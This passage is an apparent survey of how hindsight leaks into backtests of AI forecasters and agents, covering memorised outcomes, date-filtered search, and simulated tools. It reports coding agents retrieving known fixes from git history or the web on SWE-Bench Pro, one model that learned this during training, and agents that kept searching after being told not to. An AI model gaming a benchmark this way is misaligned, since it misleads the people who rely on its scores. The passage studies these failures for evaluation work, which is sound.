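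The formula assumes that leaked information never misleads, and the bonus for partial leaks applies only to the Brier score. For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, Zhang and Stadie give the gain as *w*(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the success rate without memorised solutions and *w* is now the chance of reproducing one. If a coding agent would solve 40% of its problems without memorised solutions, and reproduces one 20% of the time, its success rate rises by 12 percentage points.

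### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Testers commonly look for leakage by comparing scores on questions resolved before the training cutoff with scores on later ones. A better score on the earlier questions doesn't prove leakage. If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it, leakage may have lowered the earlier score from 0.20, or the model may have scored 0.15 without leakage because it knows that period better. Equal scores don't rule out leakage either. If both averages are 0.18, the earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have lowered their score from 0.22.

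Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot determine the size of the leak. If the tester assumes only that leaks help on average and stop at the cutoff, the leak in the first example could be anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions does not narrow the range. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) similarly conclude in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has been trained on the outcomes, any answer it gives could come from either skill or memory.

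The comparison also fails in practice. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their documented cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. They split each model's questions at the middle date and compared its forecasts in each half with the crowd's. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which an auditor would have read as leakage. The size of the gap depended on the period the questions covered. When the researchers limited all five models to questions from March 2026 onwards, no gap exceeded 0.017 and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

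### Two ways to estimate the leak

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie show that either a known cutoff date or a suitable second model is enough, under assumptions the tester has to justify.

With a known cutoff, the tester looks for a jump there. Honest performance should drift gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error measures the leak:

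*J* = error just after the cutoff − error just before it.

This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, assumes that performance without leakage would not jump at that date and that the developer has stated the date correctly. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, where leakage may be unusually small. Few articles about outcomes from the final weeks before the cutoff will have reached the training data, and some questions that resolve just after the cutoff already had nearly certain outcomes before it.

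The other method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes:

*B* = (target's error after − target's error before) − (control's error after − control's error before).

If the target's error rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22, the leak is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the target's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The control can be better or worse than the target overall, but without leakage, both models' errors would have to change by the same amount between the two periods. An old, weak model usually fails this condition because it benefits little from recent knowledge. Its error barely changes, so the calculation wrongly includes the target's benefit from recent knowledge in the leak.

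### A leak planted on purpose

To test the methods where they knew the answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They mixed in news-style articles about forecasting questions, which stated the outcomes in one copy's training data but not in the other's. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles.

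The copy that had read the outcomes did not improve on questions without articles. Its Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one article and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 articles, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions. The largest error was on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read than the formula assumed.

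The jump at the planted cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other copy, but the true average gain per question was only 0.024. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the first copy had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This lowered its scores slightly before the cutoff, when few events happened, and more afterwards, when 36% did, which widened the jump. A jump can therefore show that outcomes have leaked into a model's training data, but subtracting it from the score may overcorrect.

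### What the estimators found in recent models

Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that had later cutoffs, and none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. The test was likely to detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a leak like the planted one. Difference-in-differences with GPT-5 as the control also found no significant leakage in five models. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimated leakage for Qwen3.5 rose to 0.055.

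One test did find a jump, using ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps the forecasts models submitted before anyone knew the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts of two related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates when no leak should begin or end. Against the first pair of controls, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.034 and not significant, possibly because those models had memorised some of the same outcomes. The test is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 had memorised some outcomes, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much this raised its scores.

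The results for older models on programming problems were clearer. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5, and neither rate fell significantly at the other dates tested.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to use what it remembers about the outcomes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between questions resolved before every model's cutoff and those resolved after. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

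Because that gap comes from a before-and-after comparison, recency could explain some of it, but the study's other checks point to leakage. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training ended that September. The two models did about equally well on later questions. Each model's error also jumped at its own training cutoff, while human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard.

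Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others when they explained their forecasts (0.097 against 0.067). Yet 98.8% of their explanations did not refer to later events, so a tester who read them for signs of hindsight would have found almost none.

### What models report about their own knowledge

A tester might instead ask the model what it knows and discard the cases it says it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether this works using FinDendro, a test built from 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model must first pick the right value from three or four options. In a separate question, it picks a value together with a statement that it knows the answer or is guessing. The measure of knowledge leaves out numerical facts that a model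 could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and chance accuracy on the rest is about 27%.

GPT-5 got 76% of these facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" $55.51. Keeping only the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know would not remove remembered outcomes from a backtest, because it still got 75% of those facts right within the period it knew about, compared with 33% for later ones.

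Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In the Metaculus study, a similar instruction removed about half the gap. The two results may be compatible, since an instruction that makes a model hedge would worsen its Brier score without changing which option it gives the highest probability.

The researchers also estimated each model's actual cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. GPT-5's was the third quarter of 2024, which matches the date OpenAI gives. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023 and Meta states a cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues therefore suggest choosing backtest periods by measured knowledge, with a margin for error. That would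 give testers of Llama about ten more quarters, but the measurement has to use facts like those in the backtest, because a model that cannot recall a monthly exchange rate from 2022 may still know who won that year's elections.

Models also make mistakes about when information became public. *Total Recall* (2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that they often recall the release dates of individual statistics accurately, but for any given date are likely to treat some unreleased figures as available. A model could therefore use figures released after a cutoff date even when it tries to follow an instruction to ignore them.

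### Hiding names and dates

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline saying that Kodak shares had tripled on a loan to make drug ingredients. A model trained on later news may associate that headline with the price rise that followed. To check for such memories, the study gives the model only a company and a date and has it predict which way the price moved. A model trained on later coverage will tend to give a definite answer, but without that training it should have no basis for one. A model that cannot tell which company it is trading should also have trouble remembering what happened to the shares.

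Removing the names often fails because models can work out companies and dates from very little context, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found. Anonymizing the data can also remove legitimate information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that the same announcement may signal deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company.

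In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested whether hiding names or telling models to ignore the future makes backtests better at ranking models. They had 11 small models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, first in a 2010–2020 backtest and then in 2025, after every model's training cutoff. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Without either measure, the backtest ranking had a correlation of 0.779 with the 2025 ranking, where 1 means the same order. Hiding names reduced the correlation to 0.547, and a stronger instruction to ignore the future reduced it to 0.482. Under that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's Sharpe ratio in the backtest rose from 0.23 to 0.60, although the model lost money in 2025.

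Their own method, FinCAD, subtracts the model's memory while it writes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to appear. FinCAD calculates these scores twice, once with the financial data and once with only a prompt designed to bring out memories of that company and date, and combines them as

(1 + α) × scores with data − α × scores from memory.

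The strength α rises when the model is unusually confident about that company on that date. FinCAD raised the correlation between the rankings to 0.846. The improvement is small and is based on one year and 11 models. The method also needs token scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

FinCAD can also cut trading profits. Qwen2.5-14B started with $100,000 and traded Nvidia shares from 2010 to 2020, finishing with $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. In 2025, FinCAD made no difference to its result. Removing memory should produce this pattern, but buying the shares in 2010 and holding them would have turned $100,000 into $1,379,000, so any change that made the model buy less would also have reduced its profit. The fall alone therefore does not show how much of the profit came from memory.

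### Checking the date of each claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, which checks the reasons behind a forecast one claim at a time.

1. The model searches for material dated before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising program splits the reasons into separate claims and checks when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which the supervisor also checks.
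4. The model makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the approved claims.

To measure leakage, the researchers estimate how much each claim influenced the forecast. A claim's Shapley value, φ, is its average effect on the forecast's score when it joins different combinations of the other claims. The leakage rate is the late claims' share of the total influence:

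Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim *i* is too recent and 0 otherwise. If three claims have values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and only the last is too recent, the rate is 10%.

The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B on 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff. Accuracy is 100 × (1 − Brier score).

| Set-up | Leakage rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 80.5 |
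| Model also reviews its own reasons | 1.6% | 79.9 |
| Search with a date filter, no checking | 13.1% | 85.4 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the late claims, including those introduced by search, and kept most of the accuracy gained from search. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the instruction-only set-up had leakage rates of 0.2% to 0.6%, so false positives for leakage from the model's memory are rare.

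But the measure covers only the reasons that the model writes down. In the Metaculus study, a Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. It wrote that past conflicts suggested roughly 10–20%, then answered 4%. The model may have lowered its estimate because it remembered the outcome, or it may have had a legitimate reason. A claim checker would approve the explanation either way. The final step of TimeSPEC has the same weakness, because restricting the prompt to approved claims does not remove what the model learned in training. A model that remembers the outcome can also pick out old, accurate facts that point towards it. When Qwen3.5 reviewed its own reasons, the leakage rate fell by more than two thirds but accuracy barely changed. Either the late claims had contributed little, or the model was still using outcomes it remembered.

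### Models trained only on earlier text

A developer can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each cutoff date, using only text written by then. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this and compares trading on signals from models trained with and without later text. For one version, later text raised average returns from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) and the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Hindsight therefore accounted for about a seventh of the apparent return.

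These models are too small to represent the ones people use. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the models' accuracy on the FinDendro facts was close to chance both before and after their cutoffs. If such a model shows no sign of remembering outcomes, the reason may be only that it remembers very little. Its results also do not show how well a larger commercial model would have forecast without hindsight, which is usually what the tester wants to know.

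### Questions without an answer yet

The surest protection is to ask the model about events that have not happened. ForecastBench does this, as do tests of "nowcasting", which means estimating economic figures before their official release. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates language models on such figures in real time. The tester records each forecast with the date and the exact model version, then waits for the outcome. Because no outcome can be in the training data, the tester does not need to estimate leakage.

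Waiting for outcomes can take too long, though. Suppose the difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. A test then needs about 780 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02. By the time enough questions have resolved, the developer may have replaced both models. For trading agents, a few months of testing may also cover only a rising market, in which a strategy that buys and holds will look skilful.

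Questions that resolved between a model's training cutoff and the present can be used immediately, as long as the developer has not updated the model since the cutoff. The newest models have the fewest such questions. A model trained until last month may also beat one trained until last year just because its knowledge is fresher. That advantage matters to someone choosing which model to use today, but a researcher who wants to compare forecasting skill should match the questions by their distance from each model's cutoff.

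## Later information left in the test environment

A model whose training ended before the as-of date can still learn the outcome during the test, from the files, web pages and records the agent reads. Suppose the refund shop replays a request from March 12 with a model trained only on text up to February. In April, staff confirmed the request was fraudulent and noted this in the order record. If the replay uses today's copy of the record, the agent can refuse the refund because of an investigation that had not begun on March 12.

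### Search engines' date filters

Forecasting agents usually search the web, and testers often restrict the search to pages dated before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 Metaculus questions with known answers. They set each as-of date to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter. A language model graded each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the as-of date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

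Many of these pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017 had added launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page would not have helped. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran revealed an answer by omission, because it ran to 2025 without listing a war and so showed that none had broken out by 2024. Later information was more common with older cutoffs, because the pages had more time to change. About 46% of Google's pages contained it for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for 2025.

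To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers gave an open model from OpenAI 93 yes-or-no questions that had opened after its training data ended. With only clean pages, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only pages that gave strong evidence or the answer, it was 0.108. An ordinary backtest would show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose only questions with a page that revealed the answer, and the model did not have to find that page among dozens of others. If the leak improved scores by the same amount on the 41% of questions with such a page and had no effect on the rest, the average score would improve by about 0.055.

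Stored copies of web pages keep the text from changing, but the order of search results can still reveal later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, prominently returns articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with that conflict only in 2023. El Lahib and colleagues describe a test that returns only stored pages but ranks them with a live Google search, so it has the same weakness. A search index built from the stored pages alone would avoid it.

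### Records that staff complete later

Hospitals finalise the diagnosis codes for a stay only after it ends. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only these codes to predict which patients would die in hospital, with data on 422,534 admissions. In 97.6% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the paper's simplest model assigned the higher risk to the one who died. Its strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which a doctor making a forecast at admission would not have.

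Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because doctors often know about chronic illnesses such as diabetes from the start. The study had no comparison model without the late codes, so it doesn't show how much hindsight contributed. It also found that, of 92 studies that used the same family of hospital databases to predict events during a stay, 37 included that stay's codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

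Dates in the record can make late information look early. Hospital staff can mark a diagnosis as "present on admission", but they add that mark after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to go by the time the system stored each item. The refund shop's fraud field may carry the date of the request, March 12, while the storage time shows that staff filled it in on April 20. If the database keeps only the latest value of each field, the storage time shows that a field changed but not what its earlier value was. A shop that plans to replay its decisions should save a copy of the record each time it makes a decision.

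### Fixes left in code repositories

SWE-bench, a widely used family of tests for coding agents, takes its tasks from real bugs in public software projects. The agent receives a bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. Most such projects use git, which stores each saved version of the code as a commit. If a tester copies a whole project and resets it to an earlier version, the copy can still contain later commits, including the one that fixed the bug.

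SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove the later commits, but in 2025 it emerged that agents could still reach some of them. The maintainers corrected the test environments and cleaned up further in early 2026. Other benchmarks had the same flaw. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, which sells coding models, found it in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. During training, a model's score had jumped by 20% over a weekend because the model had learned to look up the fixes.

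Copies of the answer can remain after later commits are removed. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also copied working code from build folders and parallel source folders. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a stricter routine that erases the later commits, checks that none remain, and cancels the run if any do. The check stopped 12 runs. A later audit of 386 runs flagged five more in which the agent had opened an old commit that changed one of the same files as the fix.

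Whether those five runs involved cheating is debatable, because engineers routinely read old commits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, draws the line at purpose, treating browsing the history as honest work even if it turns up later commits, but searching for the later fix as a violation. When Gui gave models hard tasks in an environment from which the answers had been removed, nearly every model still searched for them.

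### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer 2.5, ran the largest published check of this problem. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes the company's 2026 audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. A language-model agent read each run, without seeing whether it had passed, and judged whether Opus had looked up the known fix. Opus had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes instead of deriving them. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the git history in 9%, so removing the fix from the git history alone would still have allowed most of these lookups.

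Cursor then reran the tests under stricter conditions. It replaced each project's git history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages.

| Test and model | Standard score | Score with history sealed and web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
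| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor competes with companies whose models it tested, but the result doesn't look self-serving because its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro. The leak also distorted comparisons between models. Without it, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 15 points to 6, and Composer 2.5 fell from above Opus 4.6 to below it.

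An agent that retrieves a fix might still have been able to work it out. Opus passed about 55% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks with retrieved fixes (63% of the 87.1% it passed) and about 32% without help. If it could not have solved any of the tasks with retrieved fixes by itself, its score under the stricter conditions would have dropped to about 32%, but it dropped only to 73%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

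The results of two audits appear to conflict. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve caught Opus 4.6 reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, yet Cursor's restrictions lowered that model's score by less than a point. Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve most of those tasks without seeing the answer. The set-ups also differed, and Jain notes that how often a model tries to read the answer depends on the prompt. For example, attempts became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

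Some of the lost points may be due to faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the hidden tests require details that the instructions leave out. An agent that copies the official fix gets those details right, while a capable programmer who hasn't seen it may fail.

The answer can also leak through software installed on the test machine. One task in Cursor's tests came from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The machine had a version of jq built after the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the solution.

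### What sealing takes away

Engineers search the web, read the source code of the libraries they use and consult a project's history. Sealing the test environment to keep out later information stops an agent from doing these things, which creates another difference from deployment. Adams and colleagues found that blocking GitHub also cut off legitimate research into other projects' code, and that some tasks on other benchmarks could not run without the network. In one case, an agent found a published program that resembled its task but did not solve it. The researchers did not think they could dismiss this as cheating, because recognising a similar solved problem is an important engineering skill.

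Opus's fall from 87.1% to 73.0% therefore combines the loss of leaked answers with the loss of legitimate help, and Cursor's comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A user with a new bug will give the agent web access, but nobody will have published the fix yet. Other things being equal, 87.1% is too high an estimate for that user, and 73.0% is probably too low.

Testers can remove the later information without sealing off everything else. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up deletes only the history that follows the original bug report, although it still blocks the network. *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps the earlier history and deletes the parts of reports and release notes that give the answer away. Testers could run the agent with everything available, then with only the later material removed, and finally with everything sealed. The first drop in the score would measure the effect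 of the leak, and the second would measure the value of the legitimate resources.

Removing only the later material is much harder on the web, because it requires stored copies of pages from before the fix. Jain prefers tasks from private projects, so the agent can keep its usual tools without finding the answer online. When Adams and colleagues told a model not to look up solutions, it did so less often but did not stop.

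### Cases chosen because their outcome is known

Later information can also affect which cases a tester chooses. Epoch AI explains that each SWE-bench Verified task comes with a human-written fix and tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it. The tester needs these to grade the agent, but requiring them excludes bug reports that were mistaken or that nobody managed to fix. The success rate therefore applies only to bugs known to have a testable fix, and a maintainer who opens a new report doesn't know whether it describes such a bug.

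The refund shop would make the same mistake if it tested only on fraud that it later confirmed. Suppose it receives 500 ineligible requests a month and eventually confirms 200 of them as fraud, mostly the clumsy ones. An agent wrongly approves 10% of those 200 and 40% of the other 300. The wrong-approval rate is 10% in the test, but the real rate is (20 + 120) / 500 = 28%. These errors cost the shop $5,600 a month, not the $2,000 it would estimate from the test.

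Hiding the fraud field from the agent would not correct this. The shop should draw a random sample from all of March's requests, investigate the unclear ones as far as it can, and report how many remain unresolved.

### Altering the future to find a leak

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, gives a formal test for all such leaks in a backtest's data. Let *I* and *I*′ be two versions of the data that are identical in everything available by time *t* but may differ in anything that became available later. If *A*(*I*, *t*) is the decision made at time *t* from data *I*, the backtest is free of hindsight only if

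*A*(*I*, *t*) = *A*(*I*′, *t*)

for every decision time and every such pair. In other words, changing later data must never change an earlier decision. An item becomes available when someone could first have read it, whatever date it describes. If a company publishes its March profit in May and corrects it in August, the corrected figure is available only from August.

The shop can apply this test to its March request as follows.

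1. Fix the decision time, here 2 p.m. on March 12.
2. List everything the agent can read, and note when each current value became available. The order and the customer's message were available by March 12, but "fraud confirmed: yes" was not available until April 20.
3. Run the agent on today's record and save its decision.
4. Make copies in which everything that became available after the decision time is different. In one copy the fraud field becomes "no", and in another it disappears.
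5. Run the same agent on each copy and compare the decisions.

If the agent refuses the refund when the field is "yes" and approves it when the field is "no", the field has leaked. The shop also needs the copy without the field, since staff may create the field only when they open an investigation. The field's presence would then be suspicious, and the agent might refuse whichever value it sees. Because a language model's answers vary, the shop should run each version many times. One differing pair could be chance, but refusals in 90 of 100 runs with the field and 30 of 100 without it would show a leak.

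Later information can leak even when the decisions match. Fonseca built 33 leaking programs designed to evade detection, and an automated version of this two-run test missed 18 of them. Some leaked only at times the test did not sample, and others reacted only to changes it did not try. In a third group, later values were stored under earlier dates. This would happen at the shop if it updated a customer's risk score after the April finding but stored the score under the date the account opened. A tester who trusted that date would leave the score unchanged in every copy.

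Fonseca's alternative traces which data in the program itself can reach each decision and rejects the program if any of that data became available too late. This caught all 33 leaks, but it also rejected 15 of 20 clean programs because it cannot detect when a calculation ignores a later value or cancels it out. It also relies on correct dates from the original data sources.

Neither method can detect what the model memorised in training, such as the kettle recall, because that memory stays the same in every run, however the shop's files are changed.

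The test can detect selection by outcome if the tester alters the data before choosing the cases. If changing April's fraud findings changes which March requests are chosen, the selection depends on later information. Fonseca's two-run check found this kind of leak in a market backtest that had kept only surviving companies.

### Checking backtests that agents build

Some agents build the backtest themselves, so they can introduce hindsight that the tester never supplied. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINCosmos*, had four coding agents do this for a simulated investor. The investor has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent must find its own data on the web, test the strategy using nothing later than a set date, and deliver its data, trades and report. FinCosmos leaves later data within the agent's reach and uses programs to check that:

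- every dated row in the delivered data falls on or before the cutoff;
- every trade comes on a later date than the signal that prompted it;
- companies had announced any accounting figures by the day of the trade that used them;
- the returns recalculated from the delivered trades match the reported ones.

In 120 sessions, the agents passed the cutoff check 55 times and the check on trades and signals 63 times. An agent that delivered nothing to check also failed, and 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit, so not every failure means that the agent used future data. But even in 15 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or made trades before their signals. A language model that judged the sessions without the program checks would have accepted 17 of the 35.

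No session passed every required check, and neither did any of 30 more sessions by a model without tools. This is partly because two completeness checks were very strict. Without them, two sessions would have passed. An agent that kept notes on its feedback eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts per task, so the tasks can be passed.

The programs can check only the dates that come with the data. For example, a company might announce its March profit in May and correct it in August. If the agent's source lists the corrected figure under the May date, a backtest that uses that figure for a June trade could still pass.

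## Simulated tools, response delays and access permissions

A test that contains no later information still needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. In the refund shop's test, that might be a line of fixed text, a language model or a copy of the shop's own software. The live payment system differs from all of these. It takes time to respond, sometimes fails, rejects unauthorized requests, and moves money.

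### One refund in production

Suppose the agent decides to refund a $40 jacket and calls the payment tool. In production, the call goes through seven stages.

1. The payment system checks who is calling. The agent's login may have expired.
2. It applies the access controls, the rules that decide which data and actions an agent may use, for whom and with whose approval. A large refund may need a manager.
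3. The request waits in a queue.
4. The system makes the payment.
5. Something may fail along the way. In the worst case the money moves but the confirmation gets lost.
6. A response reaches the agent. The time between request and response is the latency.
7. The side effects remain. The customer has $40 more, the order record reads "refunded", an email has gone out, and a second refund on the same order should now fail.

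Each stand-in keeps some of this and loses the rest.

| Stand-in | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reply ("refund confirmed") | The format of a successful response | Anything that depends on the request, so a second refund gets the same confirmation as the first |
| A language model that invents the reply | A sensible answer to almost any call | The real records, and any side effect the model forgets |
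| A test copy of the software | The software's own rules, so the code itself rejects a second refund | Real records, normal load, and connected systems such as the courier's |

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) filled two test copies of Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, with invented data. The first had 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses, and the second had 54,569 for a company that sells to consumers. When experienced professionals tried some of the tasks, 66.7% rated the first copy realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% the second. The agents' two data tools could only search the records, so the test doesn't show what agents would do if they could change them.

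When an agent can change records, the grader should check each change. *Gaia2* lets agents read as much as they like, but checks every change they make against a human-written reference. The comparison includes the number of calls, so a duplicate refund would count as an error. On 450 human-labelled runs, this check agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. Only 53% of the runs that the language model passed had succeeded.

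### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

Coding agents are especially hard to test with simulated tool responses because one session can include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services outside the conversation.

Williams and colleagues, whose chat forecasts relied on replaying single replies, tried a tool simulator for this harder case. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over as the agent for the last turn of each session, and GPT-5.4 invented the tools' responses. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

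- **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result. This also reproduces failures such as a lost connection.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy and return the actual output.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** These come from other sessions and show what each tool's output usually looks like.
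- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged realism. Given the start of a session and both a real and a simulated version of the final turn, it had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, very close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and their benefits added up.

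The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This comparison is better evidence for forecasting misbehaviour than the judge's choices, because it is based on what the agent did rather than how the session looked.

But the sessions came only from cases where OpenAI had the complete state of the code, which are probably the easiest to reconstruct. The aids also become less useful as the new agent departs from the old one's path. If it makes a call that nobody made before, the original session contains no response to it. Read-only access cannot show the effect of a change that was only simulated. For example, an agent that "posts" a comment on a bug report and then reads the live report won't find the comment unless the simulator adds it. A live service may also return information from after the session's date, which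 brings back the problem of hindsight.

### Why a realistic reply can still be wrong

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund order 4417, which the shop already refunded in February. The tool simulator doesn't have the real record, so it invents one with the right fields and a believable date, which shows the order as "delivered, not refunded". The agent issues the refund, and the grader, which relies on the invented record, marks this as correct. In production, the same call would either refund the customer twice or be rejected.

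A judge that looks for realism would probably not notice that a simulator always reports "not refunded", because most real orders have not been refunded. Suppose 4% of requests concern orders the shop has already refunded, and the simulator never produces such an order but is otherwise perfect. Even a judge that knew about this flaw could identify the simulated version in only that 4% of pairs. It would guess in the other 96%, and so mistake the simulated version for the real one 48% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from a perfect simulator, even though the test never gives the agent a chance to repeat a refund.

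By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's 49.5% could result from an obvious fault in 1% of sessions, along with any number of faults that the judge could not detect. The same model simulated the tools and served as the judge, so it may have accepted unrealistic responses as normal for the same reason it produced them.

The shop can check the simulated state more directly by holding back some real calls from its logs, giving them to the tool simulator, and comparing the important fields with the recorded answers. It can also test rules that must always hold, for instance that total refunds on an order never exceed the price, and that records stay consistent between lookups, as Alcobaça and colleagues require of Nubank's simulated tools.

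### Tests that stop the clock

In most agent tests, the world changes only after the agent acts, however long the agent takes to think. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this loop with a real-time one, in which the world changes at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has an action ready. With long enough intervals, the two loops become the same, so pausing the world while the agent thinks does no harm when the agent is fast compared with the events around it.

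Researchers working on self-driving cars needed a score that accounts for this. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, point out that by the time a program has found the cars in a video frame, the cars have moved. Let *y*ᵢ be the true state of the road at time *t*ᵢ, and let the program finish its *j*-th answer, ŷⱼ, at time *s*ⱼ. The answer in force at time *t* is the latest one finished before then:

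φ(*t*) = the *j* with the largest *s*ⱼ < *t*.

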